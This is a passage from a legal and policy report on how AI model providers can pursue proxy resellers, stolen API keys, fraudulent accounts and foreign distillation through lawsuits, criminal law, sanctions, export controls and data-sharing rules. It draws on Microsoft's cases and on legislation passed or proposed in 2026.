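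- The registries for .com and .me had to keep five domains with Microsoft's chosen registrar, which had to list Microsoft as their owner.
- Cloudflare and two hosting companies had to keep the defendants' servers disabled and their services suspended.
- All of them except the registrar had to take reasonable steps to stop the defendants from getting around the order, for example by renting another network address.

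These companies had done nothing wrong and were not defendants. They seldom object, because complying takes little effort and they don't much want to keep the customers involved, so few judges have had to decide how much work a plaintiff can demand of such companies. Cloudflare would probably resist an order to find every proxy serving Claude.

Freezing an operator's money is harder. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot freeze a defendant's assets before judgment merely to ensure he can pay damages. A plaintiff can still ask for a freeze if it seeks the defendant's profits, for example under trademark law, as Microsoft did in its Azure suit. The court must also have jurisdiction over the payment firm. In *Gucci v. Weixing Li* (2014), the Second Circuit threw out an order against the Bank of China because having a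 branch in New York did not give the court general jurisdiction over the bank. Freezing the money of a reseller who collects yuan through a Chinese payment app would be even harder.

### Mass-created accounts and fraudulent tenants

In two of its other suits, Microsoft was in a position similar to that of a model provider facing thousands of false accounts. One was against Storm-1152, which created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them, along with tools for defeating CAPTCHAs. On December 7, 2023, Microsoft obtained an order to seize the group's infrastructure in the United States. The defendants violated a subsequent injunction by reopening their marketplace at a new domain, and Microsoft needed a supplemental order in July 2024 to seize that domain, according to its law firm, Cahill (2024).

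Microsoft reports that sign-up traffic fell by about 60% immediately after it acted. It had also been working with Arkose Labs, a security firm, to block automated sign-ups, so the lawsuit may explain only part of the drop. The figure also predates the reopening.

The 2024 judgment permanently bars the three defendants from using false statements to obtain access to any Microsoft account or service. A provider could seek an order with the same wording against a merchant who opens Claude accounts under invented names, and each new account opened that way would be contempt of court as well as a breach of contract. Microsoft won on racketeering, trademark, trespass and other claims, none of them under the CFAA, but no one came to court to oppose it, and the judgment awards no money.

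The second suit, from 2026, concerned a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest. Software makers sign their programs with certificates that Windows uses to identify the maker. The group opened more than 580 fraudulent tenants (separate customer areas in Microsoft's cloud) and used them to obtain certificates, which it sold to people who spread malware. It got past Microsoft's identity checks with shell companies and forged government IDs, according to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation*. Undercover Microsoft investigators dealt with the operators before the court unsealed the case on May 19 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Fox Tempest for Providing Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool*).

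| | Azure keys | Storm-1152 | Fox Tempest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court and date filed | Eastern District of Virginia, December 2024 | Southern District of New York, December 2023 | Southern District of New York, May 2026 |
| How the defendants got access | Stolen keys | Automated sign-ups | Shell companies and forged IDs |
| Defendants | Four named, others unknown | Three named, in Vietnam | Four unknown |
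| Breach of contract claim | No | No | Yes |
| Latest reported order | Preliminary injunction | Default judgment and permanent injunction | Preliminary injunction |

The Fox Tempest case is the better example for AI companies that check documents. The group's members accepted Microsoft's terms to open their tenants, which gave Microsoft a contract claim. Microsoft had also revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025, and the judge treated the group's persistence as a reason for a court to intervene. An AI provider can make the same argument with records showing that new accounts soon replaced the ones it closed.

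Harm will be harder to show than it was for Microsoft, whose need for an order was obvious because of the malware and sexual images of celebrities. A reseller whose customers mostly fix code can argue that money would repair any harm, and the Ninth Circuit was skeptical of the harms Amazon claimed in its dispute with Perplexity. The provider should present evidence of misuse that it can't undo, such as dangerous requests it couldn't trace to a person. It should also be able to show that it would never collect damages from an anonymous operator.

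### The law where the operator lives

In January 2026, Microsoft sued over RedVDS, which rented disposable virtual computers to fraudsters for as little as $24 a month. It filed in the United States and, for the first time, in Britain. German authorities and Europol took part in the wider operation (Microsoft (2026)). *Microsoft moves against global cybercrime service linked to millions in fraud losses* (Chambers) reports that both lawsuits sought the marketplace's domains and information about its operators and users. Two of the fraud victims joined Microsoft as co-plaintiffs in the American case. A model provider could similarly sue alongside customers whose keys were stolen, because they can prove losses that the provider cannot.

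The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. Access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and has no consent from someone who is. That wording favors the provider over a subscriber who lends out a login. The definition does not require breaking a technical barrier, so the offense may cover conduct that American courts would now excuse.

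Section 3A adds an offense of making, supplying or obtaining tools for such crimes, with a maximum sentence of two years. The tools can be programs or electronic data, which includes keys and passwords. A person who supplies a tool commits the offense if he believes it is likely to be used in a computer crime. The offense clearly covers someone who sells stolen Azure keys. The author of general proxy software would be much harder to convict, because companies run the same software lawfully and the prosecutor would have to prove what the author believed or intended.

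The Act does not give the provider a right to sue, so a civil claim in England would rest on contract, breach of confidence or conspiracy. English courts can order an innocent company to reveal who a wrongdoer is. They can also freeze assets worldwide before judgment, which US federal judges mostly cannot. In *CMOC v. Persons Unknown* (2018), the High Court granted such a freeze against unidentified email hackers and let the victim serve papers through WhatsApp and Facebook.

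**European Union.** Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish intentional access to an information system without right, at least when the offender breaches a security measure and the case isn't minor. It also covers selling passwords, access codes and programs designed mainly for such offenses, if the seller intends that use. Its preamble states that breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability, a limit much like the one American courts reached in *Van Buren* and *Power Ventures*. Getting access with stolen keys or forged IDs should therefore qualify as an offense, but merely breaking a usage policy should not. Each participating country implements the directive through its own law. Denmark, where Microsoft believes one of the Azure users lives, does not take part and relies on its own criminal code.

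China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which took effect on October 15, 2025, prohibits a business from using fraud, evasion of technical measures or other improper means to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the holder and disrupts market competition. Chinese courts had already awarded large sums on similar reasoning. In 2022, the Guangdong High People's Court ordered a company that sold data taken through Weibo's API to pay 20 million yuan, about $3 million.

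A provider could argue that a laboratory using false accounts obtained Claude's answers by fraud. But it is unclear whether the provider "holds" those answers as Weibo holds its users' posts, because they do not exist until the laboratory asks for them. Anthropic also refuses to sell in China, so it would struggle to show that it lost anything in the Chinese market, and OpenAI would have the same problem. A provider suing in China would have to reveal its detection methods to a competitor and to a court in a country it treats as a security risk, and politics might matter as much as the statute. The law is more promising for a Chinese company whose model a proxy resells.

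### Taking an American judgment abroad

Foreign courts do not automatically enforce American court orders. The United States has signed the 2019 Hague convention on enforcing foreign judgments but has not ratified it, so each country applies its own rules.

An English court will generally enforce a US judgment only if it is final and for a fixed sum, which excludes injunctions. The defendant must also have been present in the United States, taken part in the case or agreed to the US court's jurisdiction. The location of Verisign's registry does not meet this requirement. A default judgment in the Azure case would therefore be of almost no use against the British defendant unless he met one of those conditions. English courts also refuse to enforce awards of multiplied damages, including the triple damages Microsoft sought under RICO.

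Austria enforces foreign judgments only where a treaty or regulation provides for it, and none covers an ordinary American damages award. Chinese courts have become somewhat more willing to enforce foreign judgments. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a California money judgment, and others have followed. But guidance from the Supreme People's Court excludes unfair competition and intellectual property cases from its rules on recognizing foreign judgments, and a Chinese court can refuse a judgment if the defendant did not receive a lawful summons. A provider that serves a Chinese defendant by email may therefore save months in a California case but lose its chance to collect in China.

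The remedy that is easiest to enforce across borders is an arbitration award, though providers seldom mention it in public. Anthropic's commercial terms send damages claims to arbitration, and more than 170 countries, including China, the United Kingdom, Vietnam and Austria, have joined the New York Convention on enforcing arbitration awards. If a company accepted those terms, Anthropic could collect an award against it in most places where it has assets, subject to limited defenses. Arbitration could work well against a foreign business that resold access from its own account, but it does not help against thieves or account holders whom the provider can't identify.

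### What an order cannot do

No American order can force an anonymous operator abroad to stop. He can register a new domain for a few dollars, or send customers an IP address over Telegram instead. If he picks a domain whose registry is outside the United States, the registry may ignore the order. The order does not cancel accounts he buys later, because the provider must first identify them. It also cannot recover answers that a distiller has already saved, or delete every copy of published proxy software.

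In several of Microsoft's cases, a judge partly solved the domain problem by appointing a court monitor, who can approve the seizure of new domains linked to the same defendants without another round of motions. One monitor, in a case against a Chinese espionage group, served from December 2021 until June 2025. A monitor would be useful against a large proxy network with a recognizable set of domains, but not when customers connect through bare IP addresses or when the only evidence linking an account to its old owner is a pattern in the provider's logs.

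Identifying the operators can matter more than seizing their domains. In September 2025 Microsoft seized 338 domains from RaccoonO365, a service that sold phishing kits, and that December investigators arrested people in Nigeria. In February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of another phishing group to two to three years in prison, 15 months after Microsoft had seized its domains. Even if a provider expects a seizure to disrupt a service for only a week, it may still be worthwhile if the court also grants subpoenas, because the operators' names and payment records remain useful after they move to a new domain.

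## What prosecutors, sanctions and new legislation can add

A provider may identify an operator abroad and still be unable to take effective legal action against him. The federal government can read his messages with a warrant, arrest him when he travels and cut him off from American banks. But the government decides whether to act, and its aims may differ from the provider's. During 2026 officials increasingly forcefully accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, but the penalties they announced that autumn were for other conduct.

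### Charging a proxy operator

A prosecutor using the CFAA faces the same disputes about authorization as a provider, but must win them beyond a reasonable doubt. The Justice Department's 2022 policy protecting good-faith researchers also directs prosecutors not to argue that breaking a contract automatically ended someone's permission. They may bring a case if the owner expressly revoked permission, for instance in a cease-and-desist letter that the defendant received and understood. A provider's ban notice can therefore support a prosecution as well as a lawsuit.

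Access device fraud, 18 U.S.C. § 1029, is a better fit for stolen keys. Congress wrote the statute with payment cards in mind, but it covers any code or "other means of account access" that can obtain money, goods or services, including an API key. Using or selling stolen devices with intent to defraud is a crime if it yields at least $1,000 of value in a year. Possessing fifteen or more with that intent is a separate crime, and both carry up to ten years in prison. Because the $1,000 threshold measures what the defendant obtained, a prosecutor avoids the trouble Ryanair had in proving its response costs. The law also covers acts abroad if an American company issued the device, so a merchant in Hanoi holding dozens of stolen OpenAI keys could be guilty without sending a request.

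The statute also covers devices "obtained with intent to defraud," which could include a key that Anthropic issued to someone who lied to get it. It is much weaker against a subscriber who opened an account honestly and later rented out the login.

Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison and doesn't require a stolen key, only a scheme to obtain money or property through lies sent over interstate or international wires. Two recent Supreme Court decisions affect whether false sign-up details are enough for a conviction. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), prosecutors argued that a contractor who had helped tailor the bidding rules for a state-funded project so that his company would win had deprived the victim of information it needed to decide how to spend its money. The Court unanimously held that a right to such information is not property. So a prosecutor can't rely only on the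 argument that a false name kept Anthropic from deciding whom to serve.

*Kousisis v. United States* (2025) helps prosecutors because it held that someone who uses a material lie to obtain money or property commits fraud even if he does not mean to leave the victim poorer. A painting contractor had won public work in Philadelphia by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, which only passed the paperwork along. The Court upheld the convictions even though the state received the painting work. Someone who distills a model through an API under a false name can therefore no longer treat having paid the full price as a complete defense.

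The prosecutor still has to identify the property the defendant obtained by lying. The best answer is the computing time and the responses, which the provider sells. The defense would cite *United States v. Bruchhausen* (1992), in which the Ninth Circuit reversed the wire fraud convictions of a man who lied to American manufacturers about where their equipment was going and shipped it to the Soviet bloc. The manufacturers had been paid in full, and the court held that their interest in the equipment's destination was not property. A laboratory that hides behind a Singapore account similarly conceals where the provider's service is going. *Kousisis* undercuts *Bruchhausen* because the manufacturers gave up real goods in reliance on a lie, but a California judge would have to decide how much of the older ruling survives.

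False details are probably enough if the provider checks them and would have refused the real applicant. A prosecutor could prove this with the same records of refused applications that support a civil fraud claim.

With a warrant, criminal investigators can get the contents of Discord or email messages, which the Stored Communications Act keeps from private litigants such as model providers. Arrests are harder because, of the four places where Microsoft said its named Azure defendants were based, only Britain has a working extradition treaty with the United States.

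CNAS judged in June 2026 that selling fraudulent credentials is probably criminal and that handling the payments could be money laundering, but its example of enforcement was a civil suit by Microsoft. The nearest criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted in January of economic espionage and trade secret theft. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026), and the Justice Department is appealing. Ding took secrets from his own employer, so his conviction is little guide to how a jury would treat someone who resold Claude accounts.

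### What the government did in 2026

The White House released its memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, on April 23. In it, Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, committed the administration to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" against foreign distillers. The memo directs officials but creates no duty that a provider could enforce. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

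In July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that for covert, industrial-scale distillation "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table." Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model but defended legitimate distillation and open models. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's systems.

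On September 8 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They accused Moonshot of drawing on 18 American models and described requests spread across accounts, cloud companies and proxies. They said Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

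An advisory carries no penalties, but it could help a provider in court. Federal evidence rules let a civil plaintiff offer factual findings from an authorized government investigation unless the other side shows they are untrustworthy. A laboratory would argue that the agencies had only repeated what the AI companies told them, so a provider would still need its own logs.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
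|---|---|---|
| April 22 | House committee approves H.R. 8283, a bill on model extraction | None unless Congress passes it |
| April 23 | NSTM-4 | Guides federal agencies only |
| July | Bessent's warning | None |
| September 8 | Joint advisory on six companies | None, though it may serve as evidence |
| October 19 | Sanctions on five firms connected to Ding | Binding, but not about distillation |
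| November 24 | Entity List adds an Alibaba subsidiary and six other firms | Binding, but about AI chips |

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes the November listing to officials' fear that the companies would divert advanced processors to China. The listing was not a response to Alibaba's use of Claude. On November 15, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to list the laboratories accused of distillation.

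### What H.R. 8283 would change

The U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) is the only one of these measures that describes the resale trade directly. The version introduced on April 15, which the committee later amended, defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly creates, sells or brokers accounts so that people in places like China can get around a model's location restrictions. The buyers don't have to be distillers, so a Beijing reseller whose only customer was the programmer in Shanghai would meet the definition. The definition doesn't cover someone who merely provides tools for reaching the open internet.

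The State Department would have 180 days to identify entities that had extracted models or run such networks. It would publish a list of the extractors, and a committee led by the Commerce Department would vote on whether to restrict exports to them and to the networks that helped them. The president could also freeze their American assets. As introduced, the bill applies this last power to "entities of concern," which mostly means people and companies in, or controlled from, countries such as China and Russia, so it might not cover an independent account merchant in Singapore.

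Critics object to the bill's definition of extraction, under which an "attack" can consist of nothing more than training a model in breach of the provider's terms. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports the complaint that private contracts are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they vary and change often. The article suggests requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. That would be a sensible amendment, because it would spare a customer who broke one clause under its own name and still cover the campaigns Anthropic described. The same critics want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each accusation, so that a listing does not rest on a provider's word alone.

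The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect very few additional people and to require about five federal employees (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The committee approved it unanimously, but it still needs votes in both chambers. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three other measures to that bill, all about chip exports (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). If H.R. 8283 does not pass, alone or as part of another bill, before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed in December, the first assessment would not be due until the middle of 2027.

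### What a listing would do to a reseller

The government already has three powers it could use without H.R. 8283. The first is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods, software or technology covered by export rules. To list a party, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe," based on specific facts, that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. A listing can cripple a company that buys chips, but a reseller needs accounts more than chips, and CNAS points out that Commerce did not treat access to a model through an API as an export covered by these rules. A provider could therefore keep serving a listed reseller without breaking the law, though its lawyers would be unlikely to advise it. Listed Chinese companies have also set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed.

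The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) reaches further, because once the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the Treasury can freeze a person's American property and forbid Americans to deal with them. Cloudflare, GitHub, a payment company and the provider itself would all have to cut off a sanctioned reseller, without the separate court order that Microsoft needed. CNAS also proposes a milder sanction, which would bar American companies from providing AI services to named foreigners without freezing their property.

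A reseller might challenge such a ban under IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials," which judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. The reseller would argue that a model's answers are information. The government could reply that Treasury rules generally exclude from the exemption material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal, and a model generates its answers afterwards.

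The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. The president must choose at least five penalties from a list of twelve. The IAPS policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the act could reach proxy services because it also covers anyone who provides significant financial, material or technological support for such theft.

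The October sanctions show how far beyond the thief that language can reach. They hit Ding's Shanghai start-up and MiraclePlus, an incubator that had given it seed money for a share of the company. *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs sanctions, records that MiraclePlus's funds lost access to American banks, investors and foreign exchange. A laboratory's proxy supplier could face the same treatment, but only if the government first decided that the laboratory had stolen a trade secret. Ding took confidential files, and the government's first case under the act, in February, concerned stolen cyber tools that a Russian broker resold, according to Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets*. Ordinary answers from Claude would be a much weaker basis for a finding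 of trade-secret theft, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends the Entity List and IEEPA instead for that reason.

### Export controls on a hosted model

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). This was a sharp change of practice. Commerce had advised in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export, because the seller ships nothing, and CNAS still described hosted models as outside the rules ten days before the June action.

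If Commerce can restrict a hosted model, the restriction should in principle apply to access through a proxy. Export rules depend on who finally receives an item, so a user in Shanghai would still be the recipient if the request were routed through Singapore. An operator who knowingly arranged the routing could also be liable for causing a violation or evading the rules.

In practice the burden would fall mostly on the provider. The government can impose civil export penalties on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules, and a provider sees only the proxy's address. Anthropic would therefore probably demand documents from many more customers, including honest ones. Withdrawing a model stops the proxies, but it also cuts off every other customer.

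A published rule against serving China would still help a provider's own lawsuit. The region clause in its terms would no longer look like a private preference, and the provider could more easily show that a false location mattered and that an injunction served the public interest.

### Whether sanctions would stop the access

Zhipu's record suggests that putting a company on the Entity List would not by itself keep it from using frontier models. Commerce listed Zhipu in January 2025 for its role in China's military modernization, yet Anthropic attributed millions of exchanges to it in June and July 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that by September, Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools. Supporters of tougher measures can respond that the Entity List never prohibited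 selling a model's answers to listed companies, so Zhipu's conduct shows a gap in the list's coverage, not that sanctions are futile.

Resellers are even harder to deter because they plan for enforcement. CNAS reports that CloseAI, a Chinese relay service, lists the cost of bans among its ordinary operating expenses. A freeze on American assets has little effect on a seller paid in yuan. It would have more effect on a large service that depends on American hosting or payment cards, or on a laboratory with foreign investors and customers.

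The case for sanctions is strongest against laboratories that buy from proxies. Just Security proposes warning them first, stating what they must stop doing, and increasing the pressure in stages to give them a reason to comply. This could reduce demand for distillation traffic, though students and programmers would keep buying from proxies. Limiting the laboratories' computing power may hurt them more than losing accounts would. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

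Sanctions could also harm people who use open models. Many American companies build on Chinese models that anyone can download, and a full freeze on a model's maker could leave them unsure whether they may keep paying for support or a license. The Treasury could reduce the harm by issuing a license for winding down existing dealings, as it did when it sanctioned the firms tied to Ding, but no license could settle what to do about copies already running inside other products.

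China denies the accusations. Its commerce ministry said on October 21 that Chinese AI had advanced through basic research and sustained investment, and called the trade secret sanctions malicious (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). This general denial does not address the evidence about particular accounts, but most of that evidence comes from the companies that say they are the victims. Partly for that reason, Just Security, which supports sanctions, calls for a public federal assessment.

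Diplomacy, rather than evidence, may decide whether the US blacklists a company. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes how the administration declined to list companies that an interagency panel had approved for listing, to avoid friction with Beijing. China could retaliate by restricting critical minerals. A provider should not rely on a listing that may depend on the state of trade talks.

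### Sharing data about proxy networks

When a network spreads its requests across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company sees only part of the campaign. They could see more by comparing records, but competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. Bloomberg reported in April that companies were sharing little information about distillation, even through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, because they were unsure what the law allowed.

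Most of that risk comes from what the companies do with the information. If Anthropic tells OpenAI that a group of accounts shares one payment card, and OpenAI decides for itself whether to close its accounts, a court would probably consider that a reasonable security measure. If the two agreed to refuse service to a particular wrapper, the wrapper could call it a boycott by its competitors. Sharing prices or ordinary customer lists would be riskier still. Just Security thinks narrow sharing would survive a challenge but expects cautious company lawyers to slow it down. It wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to say about distillation what they said about cybersecurity in 2014, that properly designed sharing should not raise antitrust concerns.

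CNAS also lists the Stored Communications Act as an obstacle, though the law restricts sharing prompts more than sharing account records. A provider may give records that do not include message contents to anyone except the government, but sharing contents requires a specific exception, such as protecting the provider's own rights or property. CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts, to spot matches without revealing the text. Simple hashes match only identical prompts, so a distiller could defeat them by changing a word in each. Privacy promises also limit sharing. Amazon's cloud service, for instance, tells customers that it does not share their prompts with the companies whose models it hosts.

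The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies an antitrust exemption and protection from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It covers information about stolen keys fairly well. But its definition of a threat excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service," so it probably does not cover information about a pool of rented Claude subscriptions, at least until someone evades a ban or a technical block.

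Congress extended that law only until September 30, 2026, according to the legislation tracker Legis1. Sharing done before the law expires stays protected. Before sharing anything later, a company should have its lawyer confirm that Congress has renewed the law. Without a renewal, it should share only account and network details that each company uses on its own. A bipartisan bill introduced in October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). That guidance could help smaller providers recognize distillation, but only Congress can grant an antitrust exemption.
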